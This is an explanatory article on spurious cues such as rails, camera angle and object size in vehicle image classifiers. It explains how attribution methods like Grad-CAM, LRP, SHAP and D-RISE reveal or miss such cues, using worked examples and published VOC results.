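# Spurious cues in vehicle recognition: background, camera angle and object size, and what attribution maps show of them

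## What counts as a spurious cue for a vehicle

An image classifier is a program that assigns a whole photograph to one or more classes, such as "train" or "bus". Engineers build one by training a neural network on many photographs that people have labelled, and the network learns to use whatever in those photographs correlates with the labels. In vehicle photographs, trains usually stand on rails and cars on roads, and photographers favour certain angles and distances. A classifier can therefore score well on "train" while responding mostly to the track. Researchers call the track a spurious cue if its correlation with trains doesn't hold where the classifier is used. They look for such cues by editing pictures and measuring how the prediction changes, and by drawing attribution maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed to a prediction.

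### Learning from labelled pictures

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights, and outputs one score per class. Training compares the scores with the label a person gave the photograph, computes a penalty (the loss) that grows with the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. These steps repeat many thousands of times, each time with the next batch of photographs.

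Training minimises the average loss, which *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes as E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where x is a picture, y its label, f(x) the network's output and ℓ the loss. The formula doesn't account for where in the picture the evidence lies, so a network that correctly outputs "train" because of the locomotive incurs the same loss as one that does so because of the track. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) says that training tends to settle on whichever feature is easier to learn, or less noisy. Parallel rails are probably easier to learn than the full range of things that count as trains.

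Unlike a classifier, a detector draws a box around each object it names and attaches a confidence to each box. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues ran yearly competitions in both tasks and, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (2010), considered detection a much harder test of object recognition. A classifier can be right about a picture without locating anything in it.

Much of the research on vehicle cues uses three public image collections. The 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, seven of them vehicles: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike and train. It has no truck class. ImageNet, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, has millions of pictures. Its most common version has 1,000 classes and divides vehicles finely, with separate classes for bullet trains, steam locomotives, freight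 cars and streetcars instead of a single "train" class. It also has classes for school buses, minibuses and several types of truck. COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Microsoft COCO*, uses everyday names. *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) lists COCO's vehicle classes as bicycle, car, motorcycle, airplane, bus, train, truck and boat.

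### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

The standard check on a classifier is a test set of labelled pictures that the engineers kept out of training. They usually shuffle one large collection and split it in two, so both parts come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of scene in the same proportions, from the same kinds of photographer. In VOC 2007, trains appear in 261 of the 5,011 training and validation pictures and 259 of the 4,952 test pictures, or 5.2% of each.

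That match makes the test fair, but it also carries any accident of the collection into the test. Everingham and colleagues found one such accident in their own data. They downloaded the photographs in January 2007 from Flickr, which returned recent pictures first, so the collection has more than its share of Christmas trees. A classifier that treated a Christmas tree as evidence for a sofa would have gained marks for it in the test too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that the pictures engineers use to choose between models still often contain the training set's spurious correlations, so accuracy stays high until the model is used in a new environment.

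In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by outline, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three work well on test pictures with the same layout, so no number of such pictures can show which rule the network learned. When the network was tested on pictures in which location no longer went with shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the location rule.

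A shortcut is a rule that fits the training pictures and works on test pictures from the same source, but fails when the source changes in a systematic way. Fewer rules keep working after such a change than pass the same-source test. Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", though people looking at stars and moons mostly agree that it is the outline.

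### Context, shortcut, spurious cue

Context is everything in the picture that is not part of the object itself, including other objects, the type of scene, the lighting and the spatial arrangement (Adhikari, Mopuri and colleagues, *Lost in Context*, 2024). It is informative in large part because of co-occurrence, which means that two things appear together in pictures more often than chance. In VOC 2007, a person appears in 68.9% of the pictures that have a motorbike, against about 40% of pictures overall, so a motorbike is decent evidence for "person".

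A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. A shortcut is a rule a model learns that works on the training and test pictures but fails when conditions change. A spurious cue is therefore a property of the data, and it does damage only if a model relies on it.

Not everyone defines "spurious" this way. For Steinmann and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the task as its designers intended it, even if the correlation is perfect and never breaks. Ye and colleagues say these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out what researchers mean by the word. In 126 of them, a correlation is spurious because it fails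 to generalise, in 104 because it is irrelevant, in 80 because it does harm, and in 53 because a human would not use it (many papers give more than one reason). Only 12 use the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. The definition adopted here, like that in the 126 papers, is based on failure to generalise, which can be checked by going to the place of use and counting.

Three cues recur with vehicles. *Background* is the scenery around the vehicle, such as rails, road, platform or sky. *Viewpoint* is the camera's angle and height relative to the vehicle, and *frame fraction* is the share of the picture's area that the vehicle covers. Unlike background, viewpoint and frame fraction are not things one can point to in the picture. They come from photographers' habits. Lin and colleagues noticed that a web search for "bike" returns unobstructed bikes in profile, near the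 middle of a neatly composed photo, and they call such pictures iconic. If people photographed buses close up and trucks from across the road, frame fraction alone would largely separate the two classes, much as the white-pixel count separates stars from moons.

A gap in a classifier's training is easy to mistake for a spurious cue. A classifier may miss a bus seen from above simply because no training picture showed a bus roof. This error does not show that it treats the usual camera angle as a sign of a bus. To show that, one would have to photograph a truck from the usual bus angle and find that the score for "bus" goes up.

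A drop in accuracy on a new dataset is not enough to show that a detector relied on a spurious cue. Lin and colleagues took a deformable parts model (an older design that matches templates of an object and its parts) trained on VOC and tested it on COCO, where objects are smaller on average and scenes more crowded. Its average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms, fell from 43.1 to 18.3 for cars, from 40.0 to 31.7 for trains, and only from 50.5 to 45.4 for buses. The detector probably didn't use size as a cue for cars, because this design slides the same templates over the picture at every scale, and small, half-hidden cars are hard for any detector to find. The drop shows that testing on a different dataset can reveal a failure that testing on the original one missed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

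### Rails at a level crossing

An invented example illustrates the definition of a spurious cue. Suppose that 5% of the pictures in a collection show a train, which is close to the real share in VOC, and that rails appear in 95% of the train pictures and 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 pictures, 500 show a train, and 475 of those have rails. Of the 9,500 pictures without a train, 190 have rails. So 475 of the 665 pictures with rails show a train, which means that knowing only that a picture has rails raises the probability of a train from 5% to 71%.

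The same calculation can be done in odds. Rails are 47.5 times as frequent in train pictures as in other pictures (95% divided by 2%), so their presence multiplies the odds that a picture shows a train by 47.5, from 1:19 to 2.5:1.

Suppose the classifier now runs on images from a fixed camera at a level crossing, where a train is passing in 5% of the frames. Rails appear in every frame, so the ratio falls from 47.5 to 1, and the probability of a train given rails stays at 5%. A classifier that still applies the old rule estimates that probability at 71% in every frame.

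| Invented example, per 10,000 pictures | Training collection | Level crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Train, rails visible | 475 | 500 |
| Train, no rails visible | 25 | 0 |
| No train, rails visible | 190 | 9,500 |
| No train, no rails visible | 9,310 | 0 |
| Pictures that "rails, therefore train" gets right | 9,785 | 500 |

On the training collection, the rule "rails, therefore train" is right 97.85% of the time. On a test set from the same collection, it would score higher than a classifier that used the train's shape and was wrong on 3% of pictures. At the crossing, the rule labels every frame as a train and is right in 5% of them.

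The table also shows that a same-source test can sometimes expose a shortcut, though not through the overall score. The collection contains 215 exceptions (25 trains without rails and 190 rails without trains), and the rule gets every one of them wrong. Ye and colleagues describe a measure built for this situation, the worst-group error, which is the error in whichever combination of class and cue has the highest error. Here it is 100%, but someone must first have suspected the rails and labelled them to calculate it. The stars and moons had no exceptions to find, since shape and location agreed in every training picture and in every test picture from the same source.

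The 95% for rails mostly reflects real railways, but the 2% is less reliable because it depends on which pictures without trains the collectors happened to keep. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from correlations that the sampling creates, and rails seem to involve both. Everingham and colleagues searched Flickr for trains with words that included "platform", "railway", "track" and "level crossing", which must have returned many pictures of empty track. Their annotators, however, discarded photographs that contained none of the 20 classes. They would therefore have removed any picture of bare track with no person, car or bird in it, and such pictures are some of the best evidence that rails alone don't mean a train is present. Researchers have measured how heavily real classifiers rely on rails.

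### When context is legitimate

A good classifier should use some of the information outside the vehicle. *Putting Objects in Perspective* (Hoiem, Efros and Hebert, 2006) demonstrated why well before the current kind of network became dominant. It begins with a street scene in which a smudge of pixels is plainly a car. Shown alone, the same pixels could be a person's shoulder, a computer mouse or a stack of books. The smudge is recognizable as a car because it sits on the road and is the right size for one.

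They turned this into a method for finding cars and pedestrians. It rests on a fact of perspective. For an object standing on flat ground,

real height = height in the picture × camera height ÷ distance in the picture from the horizon down to the object's base.

In their data the most likely camera height was 1.67 metres, about the eye level of a standing man, and they took the average car to be 1.59 metres tall. A car whose wheels touch the ground 100 pixels below the horizon should then be about 95 pixels high, give or take about a dozen. If a detector proposes a car 20 pixels high at that spot, it is almost certainly wrong, even if the pixels look like a car. The method combines this expected size with a rough map of which surfaces are ground, upright or sky, and with the scores of an ordinary detector that judges each small window of the picture separately. High-confidence detections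 also help to correct the estimate of the horizon, which then helps to correct the other estimates.

Hoiem and colleagues tested the method on 422 outdoor photographs with 923 cars and 720 pedestrians, some of the cars as small as 14 pixels high. With five false alarms allowed per picture, the full method missed 22% fewer cars and 23% fewer pedestrians than the plain detector. Using only camera height and horizon, without the map of surfaces, it missed 16% fewer cars. With a different detector, then among the most accurate for pedestrians, adding the method raised the share of objects found at one false alarm per picture from 57% to 66%.

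By the definition above, all of this is context, since the horizon is not part of a car. But it is not spurious, at least on ordinary streets, because perspective works the same way on all of them and the method estimates the horizon separately for each photograph. A classifier that has only learned the usual size of cars in its training pictures makes no such adjustment, so its size cue may be spurious.

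The same context can be useful on some streets and spurious on others. The method of Hoiem and colleagues often reported pedestrians in places where a pedestrian could have stood but none did. When they let it learn from 60 training photographs how common each arrangement of surfaces was, it relied too much on geometry, so they replaced the learned values with uniform ones. They suspected that the cause was a mismatch between the general outdoor scenes in training and the Boston streets in the test. The method also assumes that every object rests on the ground, so it fails on a car on the upper deck of a transporter.

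Everingham and colleagues came to a similar view of the 2007 VOC classifiers. The pictures without chairs that the classifiers ranked highest for "chair" were all indoor scenes that might well have had chairs in them. Such context helps when objects appear in their usual settings, but it fails when they appear elsewhere or when the usual setting doesn't contain them.

### Hard cases

Whether a cue is spurious depends on which label is correct, so that has to be decided first. When a haulier moves a railway carriage by road on a trailer, for example, the correct label could be "train" or "truck". The labelling guidelines of CAM2, a camera project at Purdue University, count carriages as trains and exclude trams, so under them "train" is correct. A classifier that relied on rails would be badly misled, because only 25 of the 9,335 pictures without rails in the invented collection (0.3%) contain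 a train. The road and the lorry in front would also count as evidence for "truck". That label is correct too if the system gives a separate yes or no for each class. If the system must choose a single label, whether "truck" is an error depends on what the system is for. For a motorway toll camera that charges lorries, the carriage is cargo and the road is a good cue.

A bus in a museum is clearly a bus, since the whole vehicle is in view, but a classifier that relies on the street will fail to recognize it. The street is therefore a spurious cue for an app that sorts holiday photographs, though a mild one, because few buses in holiday photographs are in museums. A camera over a bus lane will never record a bus in a museum, but it has a street in every frame, so the street can't help distinguish frames with a bus from frames without one, just as the rails couldn't help at the crossing.

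The shadow under a car is harder to classify. It is context, because it is not part of the car, but the car casts it, so it is evidence that something is standing there now. Rails stay after the train has left, so they are evidence only that trains come by at some time. This is why a fixed camera destroys the rail cue but leaves the shadow cue mostly intact. The shadow fades under an overcast sky, disappears at night, and does little to distinguish a car from a skip, though a camera that works only by day can make good use of it. A detector's box usually includes some of the shadow, while an exact outline of the car leaves it out, so the same attribution can count as "on the object" or "on the context" depending on how the annotators marked the car.

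Like rails, overhead wires stay in place when the tram has gone, though the tram needs them to run. Whether they help identify a tram depends on the alternatives. They are good evidence that a vehicle is a tram rather than a diesel bus, but very weak evidence that it is a tram rather than an electric train, which is the distinction the CAM2 rule requires. They also do little to separate trams from trolleybuses, and ImageNet has separate classes for trolleybuses and streetcars. Some cities run trams without wires through their old centres, so a classifier trained on images from the suburbs could lose the cue there. The pantograph, the arm on the roof that touches the wire, differs from the wires because it is part of the tram and travels with it.

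Inspecting the training pictures would not settle any of these cases, because whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a lake behind a waterbird. The lake is spurious if the task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds by their looks, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the lake is the relevant feature and the bird is not. Bell and Wang take the point further. Researchers who call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise rarely name the conditions to which it should generalise. They cannot mean all conditions, because some imaginable set of pictures breaks any correlation, and every cue would then be spurious, even a vehicle's wheels.

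Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on where the classifier is used. A claim that rails are a spurious cue for trains should specify that place and how often pictures without a train show rails there. In a collection of holiday photographs the rate may be 2%, and then rails are fair evidence of a train. At the level crossing it is 100%, even with the same classifier and training pictures.

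## How attribution maps are made and measured

Counting how often rails appear without a train shows whether rails are a spurious cue in a given place, but not whether a particular classifier uses them. Attribution maps, also called saliency maps or heatmaps, are one way to find out. Each map is made for one picture and one class, and gives each pixel or region a number for how much it counted towards the score for that class. The methods differ mainly in which meaning of "counted towards" they compute.

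### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier so simple that it explains itself. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the x's are pixel values and b is a constant. The size of each weight w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one picture it behaves almost as if it were, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The weights of this local approximation are the derivatives

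wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

which measure how fast the score changes as pixel i changes. The network computes all of them in a single backward pass, using the same procedure that training uses to work out how to shift its weights. Each pixel has three colour values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude.

The result is a map of sensitivity, which marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that this is different from marking what produced the score. Suppose a network's response to rails levels off once a few metres of track are visible. In a picture with plenty of track, slightly more or less of it barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though the score could fall sharply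 if all the track were removed.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers in the 2010s, slides small learned filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern appears at each place. The patterns get more complex in deeper layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that the second layer of their network responded to corners, the fourth to dog faces and the fifth to whole objects.

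Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, uses the last of these layers. It needs a network that adds up each final feature map over all places and then computes the class score as a weighted sum of the totals. If fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at place (x, y), and wₖ is its weight for the class, then the map is

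M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y).

Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the values of M over all places add up to the class score. In an invented example with three places, the score for "train" gets 6 points from a place with locomotive wheels, 4 from a place with bare track and −2 from a place with houses, which this network treats as evidence against a train. The score is 8, and the map shows how much each place contributed.

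Most networks in 2015 had further layers between the feature maps and the score. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and retrained, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by getting the weights from gradients. For each feature map Aₖ they averaged the derivative of the class score over all Z places,

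αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(x, y),

and then computed

map(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(x, y)).

On a network of the kind CAM requires, the α's equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM adds a cut-off at zero, which removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. In the three-place example, the cut-off would change the houses' value from −2 to 0, so the map would total 10, although the score is 8.

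Both methods show only roughly where the network's late layers detected patterns that support the class. The grid is often 14 by 14, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell is 16 pixels across, and a wheel and the rail under it can easily share a cell. Each cell also responds to a patch of the picture larger than itself, so attribution on the ballast beside a train may come partly from the train.

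### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the score itself and divides it up among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts at the output, where the "relevance" equals the score f(x). Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer, so that

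f(x) = Σₚ Rₚ,

where Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. Positive values are evidence for the class and negative values are evidence against it.

Conservation alone doesn't determine the map. Giving every pixel an equal part of the score would satisfy it too, and such a map would be useless. Bach and colleagues are explicit that their definition is a set of constraints, which several different algorithms can meet. One common rule gives each input a part in proportion to what it contributed. If unit i added zᵢⱼ (its activation times the connecting weight) to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all such contributions to j, then

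Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ.

The small constant ε keeps the relevance values from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of +3 and −2.99 sum to 0.01, so without ε the two inputs would receive 300 and −299 times the relevance of the unit they feed.

This protection can also make some of the relevance disappear. For example, if a unit has relevance 2 and inputs of +3 and −1, setting ε to 0 assigns the inputs 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Setting ε to 1 assigns them 2 and −0.67, so a third of the relevance is lost. The network's constant terms can absorb some relevance as well. A second rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, and in one common setting it assigns the same two inputs 4 and −2. All three results are valid LRP, so a picture's LRP map is well defined only once the rule and its settings are known.

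*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) applies both rules to a neural network and extends LRP to Fisher vector classifiers. This older design summarises the statistics of many small patches in one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to the list. For these classifiers, the last step of LRP spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

LRP and the gradient can disagree even on the simple weighted sum. The gradient of a pixel is its weight w, while its relevance is w times its value x. A black pixel (x = 0) with a large weight has a large gradient but no relevance, because it contributes nothing to this score but would contribute a lot if it were brighter.

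### Hiding parts of the picture

Other methods work by hiding parts of the picture and recording how the output changes, without using anything inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across pictures and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. They wanted to know whether the classifier was responding to the object or just to its surroundings. In their examples, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the object. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the predicted class to "tennis ball".

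Their car example shows that a strong response inside the network may have little influence on the output, so it helps to test the output directly. The feature map with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but hiding a wheel affected the classification more.

Occlusion measures how much a classifier's score drops when one part of the image is hidden and the rest is unchanged. It can miss a cue the classifier uses if another cue can replace it. For example, if a classifier can recognise a train by either the locomotive or the rails, hiding only the rails may barely lower the score.

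Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deals with this by hiding parts in many combinations. On pictures the parts are usually superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The method approximates the score by

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ,

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, φ₀ is the score with everything hidden, and φᵢ is the credit for patch i. The credits are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To compute one, imagine revealing the patches one at a time, note how much the score changes when patch i appears, and average that change over every possible order:

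φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M!] · [f(T with i) − f(T)].

Here M is the number of patches, the sum runs over every set T of patches that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of patches in T. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only credits of this additive form that have three properties they wanted. One of the three, local accuracy, means that φ₀ and the credits add up to the actual score.

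With 50 patches there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so nobody computes this exactly. Kernel SHAP scores a sample of them and fits g by weighted linear regression. Pictures with almost everything hidden or almost everything visible get the largest weights. With ten patches, a picture that shows only one of them counts 70 times as much as a picture that shows five.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides parts of the image at random and fits no regression. It measures a pixel's importance as the model's average score over all the random masks that leave that pixel visible, a definition also given in *Explaining by Removing* (2020).

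A hypothetical classifier shows how far the three can differ. Suppose a picture is divided equally into a locomotive, rails and sky. The classifier's score for "train" is 0.95 with everything visible, 0.85 with the rails hidden, 0.45 with the locomotive hidden and 0.05 with both hidden. Hiding the sky never changes the score. Suppose also that RISE hides each region half the time.

| Invented example | Locomotive | Rails | Sky |
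|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: drop in score when hidden | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Kernel SHAP: average change when revealed | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| RISE: average score when visible | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Kernel SHAP gives the rails more credit than occlusion does because it includes the case in which the locomotive is hidden and the rails raise the score from 0.05 to 0.45. The SHAP credits add up to 0.90, the difference between the scores for the full picture and the empty one. RISE gives even the sky 0.58 because that is the average score over all masks. Only the differences between values within a RISE map are meaningful, so a value well above zero doesn't show that a region is important.

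All three methods also depend on what replaces the hidden part. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that revealing an oval region on a plain canvas may make a classifier output "balloon". Similarly, a classifier might treat a grey rectangle over the rails as a road.

### D-RISE: explaining a detector's box

A detector proposes many candidate boxes for each picture instead of giving a single score per class, and the boxes move when part of the picture is hidden. Explanation methods made for classifiers work badly when applied to the confidence of one box. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues found in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that on YOLOv3, a widely used detector, Grad-CAM highlighted every object of a similar kind instead of explaining the chosen box. Their alternative, D-RISE, keeps the random masks of RISE but changes what is measured.

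1. Draw a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, and set each cell to visible or hidden with equal probability. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount so that the cell borders don't always fall in the same places.
2. Multiply the picture by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and run the detector on the result.
3. Compare every box the detector now proposes with the box to be explained, and keep the similarity of the closest match.
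4. Repeat with about 5,000 masks and add them all up, each weighted by its similarity.

The similarity in step 3 is a product,

similarity = overlap × class match × objectness.

Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Class match is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of class probabilities, so 1 means identical proportions. Objectness is the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object, and the method leaves it out for detectors that don't report it. Suppose a mask hides the road under a bus, and the best remaining box has an overlap of 0.8, a class match of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95. The mask's weight is the product of the three, about 0.68. If the box shrinks until the overlap is 0.4, the weight halves, even though the detector's confidence that it has found a bus is unchanged.

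The finished map shows which parts of the picture need to be visible for the detector to draw this box with this label. It can also explain a box the detector failed to draw, because the target in step 3 can be any box. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues did this for a backpack a detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. The method is slow, taking roughly 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, another common detector.

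### Two measures of context use

To compare classifiers or classes, researchers reduce each map to one number. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the outside-inside ratio in *Analyzing Classifiers* and computed it for the VOC classes. It divides the average attribution per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it:

ratio = (attribution outside ÷ pixels outside) ÷ (attribution inside ÷ pixels inside).

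Adhikari and colleagues use the context share instead, under the name "context volume attribution":

context share = attribution outside the object ÷ attribution in the whole picture.

The difference matters when objects vary in size. For example, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels could have 60 units of attribution on the object and 40 on the context, both when the object covers 20% of the frame and when it covers 60%.

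| Invented example | Object covers 20% | Object covers 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution per pixel inside | 60 ÷ 2,000 = 0.030 | 60 ÷ 6,000 = 0.010 |
| Attribution per pixel outside | 40 ÷ 8,000 = 0.005 | 40 ÷ 4,000 = 0.010 |
| Outside-inside ratio | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Context share | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Context share if attribution were spread evenly | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The context share stays the same while the ratio rises sixfold because the share measures how much of the total credit goes to the context, and the ratio measures how densely the credit lies there. An evenly spread map has a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the object, but its context share is the fraction of the picture that isn't object. A share of 0.40 is therefore low for a small vehicle and unremarkable for one that fills most of the frame.

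For a single picture, with the same map and the same outline of the object, one number converts into the other. If c is the context share and a is the frame fraction,

ratio = [c ÷ (1 − c)] × [a ÷ (1 − a)].

The formula doesn't make results from different papers comparable, because papers report averages over many pictures, and applying the formula to averages doesn't generally give the average ratio. The two pictures in the table have an average ratio of 0.58, but putting their average share (0.40) and average frame fraction (0.40) into the formula gives 0.44.

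Adhikari and colleagues compared objects covering less than 20% of the picture with objects covering 30 to 50%, found similar context shares, and concluded that object size has no marked effect on how a model uses context. If the share were 0.40 in both groups, and the objects typically covered 15% and 40% of the picture, the ratio would be 0.12 for the small objects and 0.44 for the large ones. Someone using the ratio would instead report that the classifier relies on context almost four times as heavily when the object is large.

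The two papers also draw the border of the object differently. Adhikari and colleagues use an exact outline, while the ratio uses a box. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the box round an aeroplane at take-off contains a good deal of sky, so attribution on that sky counts as attribution on the plane. Boxes can also be too tight. The ratios were higher on ImageNet than on VOC, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say this is because ImageNet boxes often cover much less of the object. The border can also depend on what annotators count as part of the object. When Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues averaged D-RISE maps for sinks in COCO, they found attribution above the box, where the tap was, because the annotators hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink.

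The treatment of negative attribution also affects the context share. In the CAM example with wheels at 6, track at 4 and houses at −2, the share is 0.25 if the negative value is included and 0.40 if Grad-CAM's cut-off removes it. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe their ratio as a measure of positive relevance, but their formula as printed sums positive and negative values, so background evidence for and against the class could cancel out.

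The choice of method can matter more than any of this. With the same classifier, the context share for the picture of the locomotive, rails and sky is 0.17 with occlusion, 0.28 with Kernel SHAP and 0.59 with raw RISE values, so a context share is nearly meaningless unless the method is named. Adhikari and colleagues used Grad-CAM and four other methods in their comparison, but left out SHAP because they considered its maps of pictures too uneven.

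A map can have a high value and still be correct. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a correct map has to put attribution there, and a test that gives higher scores to maps that stay inside the car's box would mark it down.

### Cues that have no place

Both measures assume that a cue occupies a particular region of the image. This is true of rails, which a map can put attribution on, but not of viewpoint or frame fraction, which affect how the whole vehicle appears. If a classifier uses either one, the attribution can only go to the parts or edges that carry the cue, such as the windscreen that is visible from the front or the outline that makes the bus look large.

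An attribution map can lie entirely on the vehicle even when the classifier responds only to frame fraction. Consider a crude classifier that adds up the brightness of all 10,000 pixels in a picture and answers "bus" if the total is above 4,000, much like the white-pixel rule that would have separated the stars from the moons in the toy task of Geirhos and colleagues. If every vehicle is white (1) and every background black (0), its answer depends only on how much of the picture the vehicle fills. For a bus that covers 60% of the picture, LRP gives 1 to each white pixel and 0 to each black one. All the attribution is on the bus and the context share is zero, as one would hope to see from a classifier that recognises buses by their shape.

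The gradient map of the same classifier is flat. Brightening any pixel raises the total by the same amount, so every pixel gets a 1, the context share is 0.40 and the ratio is 1. Someone who saw only this map might suspect the classifier of using the background. Both maps are computed correctly, but neither shows that the classifier is measuring size.

Attribution maps for face classifiers have the same limit. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for "big nose" with one for "pointy nose", using the plain gradient and two related methods. The maps for both highlight the nose and don't show which of the two properties either classifier responds to. *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes more generally that heatmaps can't explain well attributes that have no specific location, such as size and colour. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) adds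 pattern and texture, which have a location but share it with the object's other properties.

An attribution map that highlights the front of a bus is consistent with at least two explanations. The classifier may recognise the front of a bus, which is what its designers want. Or it may label any large vehicle seen head-on as a bus, because the buses in its training pictures faced the camera and the trucks didn't.

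An edit test helps separate the effects of background, camera angle and object size by changing one cue in a picture, leaving the rest alone and measuring how the prediction changes. Occlusion is a simple edit test, but it can only hide parts of the picture. Testing camera angle requires a picture of the same vehicle from another angle, and testing object size requires a picture in which the same vehicle fills more or less of the frame. Even then, it's hard to change only one cue. Enlarging a bus from 20% to 60% of the frame also cuts the visible background from 80% to 40%, so if the score rises, the cause may be the larger bus or the smaller amount of street. Repeating the test against a blank backdrop would help to show which.

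## Rails and platforms as cues for trains

Rails and platforms occupy a distinct part of a photograph, so an attribution map can show whether a classifier responds to them. In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared an older kind of classifier with a deep network and found relevance on the tracks. Other researchers, who were using attribution maps to trace the outlines of objects, found by accident that their outlines of trains kept including the rails.

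### A Fisher vector classifier and a deep network

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained the older classifier, a Fisher vector model, on the VOC 2007 images. The network was CaffeNet, pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned on the VOC 2012 images. They gave it large crops from the corners and centre of each image, rather than close crops around each object, to see how it used the surroundings. They then ran both models on the 2007 test images and made the attribution maps with LRP.

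The researchers print the Fisher model's maps for two photographs of trains and comment that it makes sense for rail tracks to count as evidence for "train". To check that the Fisher maps were not arbitrary, they replaced regions of a picture with random features one by one, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. This supports the maps in general, but the test covered regions of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the score for "train" came from the tracks.

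The researchers calculated an outside-inside ratio for each class, which compares the average relevance of a pixel outside the object's box with that of a pixel inside it. The table gives the ratios for the seven vehicle classes, with each model's average precision (out of 100) for comparison.

| Class | Ratio, Fisher | Ratio, network | Precision, Fisher | Precision, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
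| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 79.1 | 88.1 |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.23 | 66.4 | 79.7 |
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Bus | 0.28 | 0.26 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| Motorbike | 0.25 | 0.24 | 69.3 | 79.3 |
| Train | 0.38 | 0.41 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 | 56.0 | 72.1 |

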